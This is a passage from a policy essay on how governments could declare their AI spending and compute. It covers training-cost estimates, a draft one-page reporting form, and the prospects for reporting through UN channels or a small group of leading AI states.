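These are the prices of using models. Building them has also become cheaper, because developers keep finding methods that need less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that such progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

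A rough calculation shows how little the computing for a frontier model can cost. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100. At the Indian AI mission's lowest tender price of 134 rupees an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about 930 crore rupees, slightly less than the mission's budget for 2026–27. India would also need the algorithms, data and people to train such a model, but a rival that looked only for enormous budgets could overlook a state that had all three.

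The strongest reason to take budgets seriously is that the final training run is only part of the cost. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* goes further, calling the growth of computing "the key to AI progress".

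Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research computing and labour work together:

- **Software progress** is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the computing with the same staff would speed up progress by about 37 per cent, while doubling both would double the rate of progress. The exponents are assumptions, but the model shows why a yearly budget can be more useful than the cost of a single AI model. The budget includes the failed experiments as well as the run that worked. It is a reasonable guide to how much effort a government is making, although two governments with equal budgets could be a year or more apart in what their AI models can do.

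Kaplan's disclosure also affects which programmes should count as frontier AI. The AI laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of this year's Claude models fall below it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. But at a sixfold improvement a year, better methods would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. An AI form would work better if it did not depend on the size of training runs at all.

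### Counting chips as well as money

In the invented example, the number of chips was the only figure that was the same for all three states. Governments could report such physical quantities alongside their spending.

A plain count of chips is not enough, because newer chips do more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled. Analysts often convert such numbers into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, but the conversion depends on the task. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the connections between chips also matter. Governments could list their chips by model and number and leave the conversion to outsiders, as with currencies.

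A large data centre's power use in megawatts is easier to check than its chips, because outsiders can see the power lines and cooling equipment it needs. But a site with inefficient chips uses more electricity for the same computing, so power alone would overstate its computing capacity.

Figures for spending and chips are most useful together, because each can be checked against the other. A government that declared 10,000 new chips and 40 million dollars of spending would have paid 4,000 dollars per chip, which is far too little for an advanced AI chip, and others could ask who had paid the rest. The check would fail if both figures left out the same hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved 3 billion dollars' worth of chips to China through Malaysia, and purchases like these could easily be missing from both figures.

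Capacity also doesn't show what the chips are used for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing. Governments could do the same, but outsiders would struggle to check these figures without access to the data centres.

Another possibility is to measure the models themselves. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply, shows how this can mislead. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3. Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. A government could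 do the same, whereas hiding a data centre is expensive.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that the low computing needs Kaplan disclosed undermine agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models may well have used more. If the worry is right, one undeclared small cluster could defeat a ceiling on large clusters, while a voluntary list of chips, meant only to reassure, would lose less of its value.

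### A draft form

A form based on these rules could fit on one page. Governments would use it to report their AI spending over a stated 12-month period, in their own currency and at current prices.

| Line | What the government enters |
|---|---|
| 1. Computing bought | Outlay on chips, servers and data centres |
| 2. Computing rented | Outlay on rented computing and model access, and sums committed for later years |
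| 3. Running costs | Outlay on electricity, repairs and staff |
| 4. Research | Outlay on grants and contracts not counted above |
| **Total outlay** | **Outlays in lines 1 to 4** |
| 5. Shares in companies | Price paid and percentage owned |
| 6. Loans and guarantees | Face value, grant equivalent and discount rate |
| 7. Tax relief | Estimated revenue given up |
| 8. Land and power | Market value minus the price charged |
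| 9. Computing available | Chips by model and number, megawatts, and the share used for AI |
| 10. Coverage | Whether the form includes classified work, regional governments and state-controlled companies |

In the invented example, A would enter 400 million dollars in line 1. B would enter 100 million in line 2, with another 400 million committed. C would have no outlay but would enter a face value of 400 million and a grant equivalent of 62 million in line 6. All three would enter 10,000 chips in line 9, so readers could see that the programmes were about the same size.

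The grant equivalent of a guarantee is one of the least reliable entries, because it depends on a hypothetical interest rate. If C's company could have borrowed at 7 per cent without the guarantee, instead of the assumed 9, the grant equivalent would fall from 62 million to 33 million. The market value of land and power is just as uncertain in a country without a market for them. Staff costs are uncertain because many engineers work on AI for only part of their time.

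Line 10 is the easiest to falsify. A government with a secret programme could state that its total included all classified work, and nobody outside the government could disprove this from the budget. Line 9 offers a partial check, because a large secret programme would need enough chips and electricity that another government might notice.

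## Whether governments would report AI spending, and through which channel

Governments would need a reason to fill in such a form and somewhere to send it. No government seems to have proposed that states declare their AI budgets. If one has, the proposal is most likely among the submissions on military AI that 32 states sent the UN in 2025.

### The nearest proposals

Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, comes closest, recommending that OSCE states voluntarily share estimates of their military AI budgets and research, as well as information on AI weapons and the doctrines for using them. States in other regions would set up similar exchanges. The model is the Vienna Document's exchange of defence plans, in which governments also estimate their research spending up to five years ahead, if they can. An AI figure in such an exchange would therefore give earlier warning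 of a build-up than one in UNMilEx.

Miotto favours such exchanges because governments would probably refuse anything more intrusive. A state that has deployed advanced military AI will not want to tell an adversary where that AI fails, so it is unlikely to agree to measures such as system cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits and reveal much more than a budget estimate does.

But Miotto's proposal would miss most of a frontier AI programme. It covers only narrow AI in the kinds of weapons listed in the Vienna Document, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and leaves out warships and nuclear command systems. A ministry that trained a large general-purpose model would have nothing to declare until it put the model in one of the listed weapons.

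Most other proposals for confidence-building on AI do not cover spending. Those Miotto surveys include crisis hotlines, shared reports of accidents, simulated crises and joint declarations on human control. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, found growing support for such measures but no advanced talks between states on what the measures would contain.

The United Nations advisory board on disarmament went a little further in July 2026, listing "voluntary transparency declarations" among possible measures for new technologies, but it didn't specify what states would declare. Its separate list for military AI has information-sharing, common testing standards, structured dialogues and help for states with less technical capacity. Neither list mentions spending, but the board will not make its full recommendations until June 2027, so governments can still ask it to include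 spending.

Governments could report AI spending through three channels. Nobody has tried any of them, so the entries below are estimates based on the UN record.

| | Remark on the UNMilEx form | UN talks on AI | Small group of leading AI states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely participants | Mostly European states, with Japan and the Republic of Korea | Perhaps 20 to 30 states, without the United States | Two to ten states, if the United States and China agree |
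| What they would report | One total for military AI | Separate totals for military and civilian AI | The full draft form, including chips |
| Who would collect it | UNODA | UNODA for military AI, nobody yet for civilian AI | A technical body that every member accepts |
| What others could check | The total against the national budget | The totals against the national budget | Spending against chips, with a right to ask questions |

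### A remark on the UN's military form

The quickest way to start would be to ask states to mention AI in the explanatory remarks of their UNMilEx reports, as UNODA already does for military space spending.

The space precedent is discouraging because it shows that governments vote for transparency much more readily than they report figures. No state mentioned space in the July 2025 document, twelve years after the UN expert group behind the idea issued its report. Yet in December 2025 the General Assembly voted 173 to 3 to call on states to support "the full range" of the group's recommendations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Israel and Ukraine voted against. Some governments may include space spending in their totals without mentioning it, and UNODA's appeal of February 2026 may have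 produced a few remarks since.

Reporting on AI might do better, because a government that cares about the subject could start without anyone else's agreement. The Republic of Korea and the Netherlands, which sponsor the UN resolution on military AI, both filed UNMilEx reports in 2025. Either could add an AI figure to its remarks by the next deadline, 30 April 2027, and use UNODA's online tool at the same time to propose an AI line for all other governments. If even the sponsors did not do this, there would be little reason to expect other governments to.

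A remark would cover only military spending. The United States, China and Russia are all missing from the July 2025 document, so the figures would probably come from the countries whose AI programmes worry their rivals least.

### The UN's talks on AI

In the General Assembly's annual debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how UN discussion of AI and security grew in 2025, when the Secretary-General published a first report on military AI and talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York.

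Governments agree much less than this interest might suggest:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, General Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Civilian AI, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The most important change is in the United States' position. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia opposed the draft on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US explanation that the text risked leading to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control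 over a critical technology".

The main new step in that text, resolution 80/58, was three days of informal talks. If the United States thought those talks could lead to centralized control, it would presumably think the same of a UN request for budget figures. But it can hardly object to the figures themselves, since it already publishes more about its AI research spending than most governments do. An independent institute could add the published American figures to a register without asking Washington to file anything. This would not work for China, which publishes no total.

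Neither China nor any member of the European Union was among the ten states that opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained. That is weak evidence that they would report their AI spending, because the resolution required no disclosure. On the same day, the Assembly voted on a text demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. It received 49 fewer votes in favor, and France and the United Kingdom voted against it, though neither had opposed resolution 80/58. A request for spending figures would be voluntary, but it would call for something specific from the states with the most to disclose.

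*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend the informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, and that Russia firmly opposed any binding measures. Participants discussed options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, which would include a spending declaration, but reached no consensus. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, proposed that states work out possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session, and UNODA had to give the First Committee a written summary of the talks. Any government that wanted to propose a spending declaration could do so through either route.

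According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, also weakened November's agreement on autonomous weapons, which leaves open whether future rules will be binding. A declaration that was voluntary from the start would avoid a dispute over binding rules, though probably not the American objection to the UN's role.

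A modest number of governments can be expected to reply. The 2025 request for views on military AI received 32 submissions, about a fifth of the 165 votes for the 2024 draft, although Ebo mentions that several more arrived late. That request was only for governments' views, which a foreign ministry can write by itself. For a spending figure, it would need help from the finance ministry and probably several others.

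The UN discusses civilian AI separately, through an international scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft resolution on the UN's role in this work, and the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved it by a margin that was narrow for a UN text. The table uses the figure of 47 abstentions from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42.

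Much of the opposition was about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. A spending proposal in the same forum could easily become part of the argument over who should run UN discussions of AI, although none of these objections shows hostility to publishing budgets.

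Smaller states seem to want access to AI more than information about other countries' budgets. Cuba said developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. The form drafted above might interest these states more if it had a line for computing that a government gives or lends to other countries. That line would also give donors some credit for reporting.

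The division between military and civilian talks also causes an accounting problem. Resolution 80/58 deals with military AI, and Kommersant reports that the Russian draft excludes military AI. A government that wanted to declare all its AI spending would have to split the total between two forums, and spending on shared computing centres could be counted twice or not at all.

### A small group of leading AI states

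A small group could avoid this split by choosing its own definition. If the aim were to reassure the two largest rivals, the group would have to include the United States and China. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* (2025) argues that these two countries in particular need confidence-building measures on new military technologies. France, India, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom would be natural additions.

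Members could agree on a method, as Argentina and Chile did, and adopt the Vienna Document's right to ask questions. They could also keep the figures among themselves, which would make it easier to share classified totals and chip counts, but legislatures, researchers and states outside the group would not see them.

There is some precedent for rivals agreeing on modest exchanges. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that talks between the United States and China in 2024 led to an agreement emphasizing human control over nuclear command systems. But the agreement was a statement of principle and required neither side to share data.

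Cyber security is a better comparison. Between 2013 and 2016, the OSCE adopted 16 voluntary measures on it, including exchanges of information on national doctrines and strategies. It did so while relations between two of its members, Russia and the United States, worsened sharply over Ukraine. Miotto cites research finding that even unfriendly states are likely to share cyber doctrines, but unlikely to let one another observe cyber exercises. A budget total is more like a doctrine than an exercise because it doesn't show a rival how anything works, though a detailed list of chips is more sensitive.

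Recent attempts outside the UN to agree on responsible military AI have lost support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on the subject at a 2024 summit in Seoul. China did not, though it had endorsed the previous summit's declaration. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the next document, meant to put the earlier ideas into practice.

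If the United States or China refused, middle powers could still begin. Romansky argues that European small and middle powers have an important role in talks on military AI. A group of European states with Japan and the Republic of Korea could agree on definitions, test the form and publish a few years of results. This would show whether the method works, though the figures would reassure hardly anyone and the exercise, like the UN's trial of 1979 and 1980, would leave out the governments that most distrust each other.

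### The case for reporting

Reporting a yearly AI figure would take little work for a government that already counts its AI spending. The United States could copy the total that its agencies compile for AI research, and India could copy the outlay on its AI mission. The advisory board distinguishes measures that build trust, which often take long political effort, from measures that build confidence, which can work even when trust is low. Copying a published number into a common table is among the least demanding measures of the second type.

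Early reports would also provide a baseline. The American think tank CNAS (2021) described military spending on AI as relatively modest and fears of an arms race as overblown. Harvard's Belfer Center cites an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from 4.6 billion dollars in 2022 to 9.2 billion in 2023. The Pentagon requested 46 billion for AI infrastructure for fiscal year 2027, five times the 2023 world estimate.

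Part of this increase must be real, and part must come from counting data centres as well as research and software. Nobody can confidently separate the two, because no government has used one definition throughout. If the main military powers had declared even a rough total every year since 2021, their rivals could now see a trend. A state that starts reporting after a crisis has begun will have no earlier figures to show that its spending is normal.

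The best argument for reporting AI spending is probably that it would benefit a country's own legislators and taxpayers, because this benefit does not depend on what other countries do. According to Ebo, the Secretary-General's 2025 report on military spending calls for more transparency partly to increase accountability at home. An AI declaration could improve domestic accountability more than UNMilEx does, because few governments publish a total for AI. To sign off on a figure every April, a ministry would have to find out what it was spending.

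### The case against, and some replies

The most serious objection is that a low figure could falsely reassure people, especially where companies build the systems that the armed forces use. Romansky points out that private companies' lead in AI makes it harder to judge how advanced a country is. The advisory board also warns that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold governments to account at a time when states deliberately spread false information.

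A note on what the total leaves out would help with honest omissions but not with lies. A government that files a false figure takes some risk, because others may later find chips or contracts that contradict it, and it could avoid that risk by filing nothing. But this deters lying only if someone is likely to find the evidence. A total without physical quantities such as chips or electricity could do more harm than good between hostile states, although it would still be useful at home.

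Publishing the figures might also speed up competition. A defence minister who learns that a rival spends twice as much has a strong argument for a larger budget. Romansky describes states that already refuse limits for fear that rivals would take full advantage of AI.

These ministers already have figures to quote, however, and most come from announcements, which tend to be larger than the eventual spending. A register of actual spending would therefore often give rivals a smaller number than the one they had been using. But it could also reveal a large programme that nobody knew about, so it would be rash to count on a calming effect.

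Secrecy is a stronger objection for small programmes than for large ones. A total for the whole American government conceals any single project fairly well. If a country has only one AI project, its total is that project's budget, and a rival could work out roughly how many chips it had bought. Governments may also find a low figure embarrassing, since those that want to deter others have reason to look stronger than they are, and few would want to admit that a national AI programme had spent a hundredth of what its announcement implied. Such governments could report late or report a range, though either would make the figure somewhat less useful.

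The burden of another UN report is easier to limit, because governments could declare AI spending on an extra line in UNMilEx instead. Ebo has questioned the value of UN reports that draw only a few replies every year. Ebo also found value in clear and specific requests, citing one on verifying nuclear disarmament that drew 18 replies, and a request for an amount of money would be very specific. Most states with little technical expertise could file a nil report in a few minutes, which should ease the advisory board's worry that technical measures will exclude them.

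Governments might also never agree on a definition of AI. Romansky observes that some talks on military AI have stalled over definitions, and the UN spent most of the 1980s in a similar dispute over military budgets. If the aim is only reassurance, each government could avoid this dispute by publishing its own definition and keeping it the same from year to year.

Some states would object for the opposite reason, that a declaration requires too little. According to UNIDIR, a number of governments insist that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding agreement. India, Brazil and Iraq made a similar complaint about military budgets in 1989. The objection would be fair if the leading AI states offered spending figures in exchange for dropping talks on binding rules. It is weaker while the largest powers oppose such rules anyway, because there would be no binding agreement for a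 voluntary declaration to replace.
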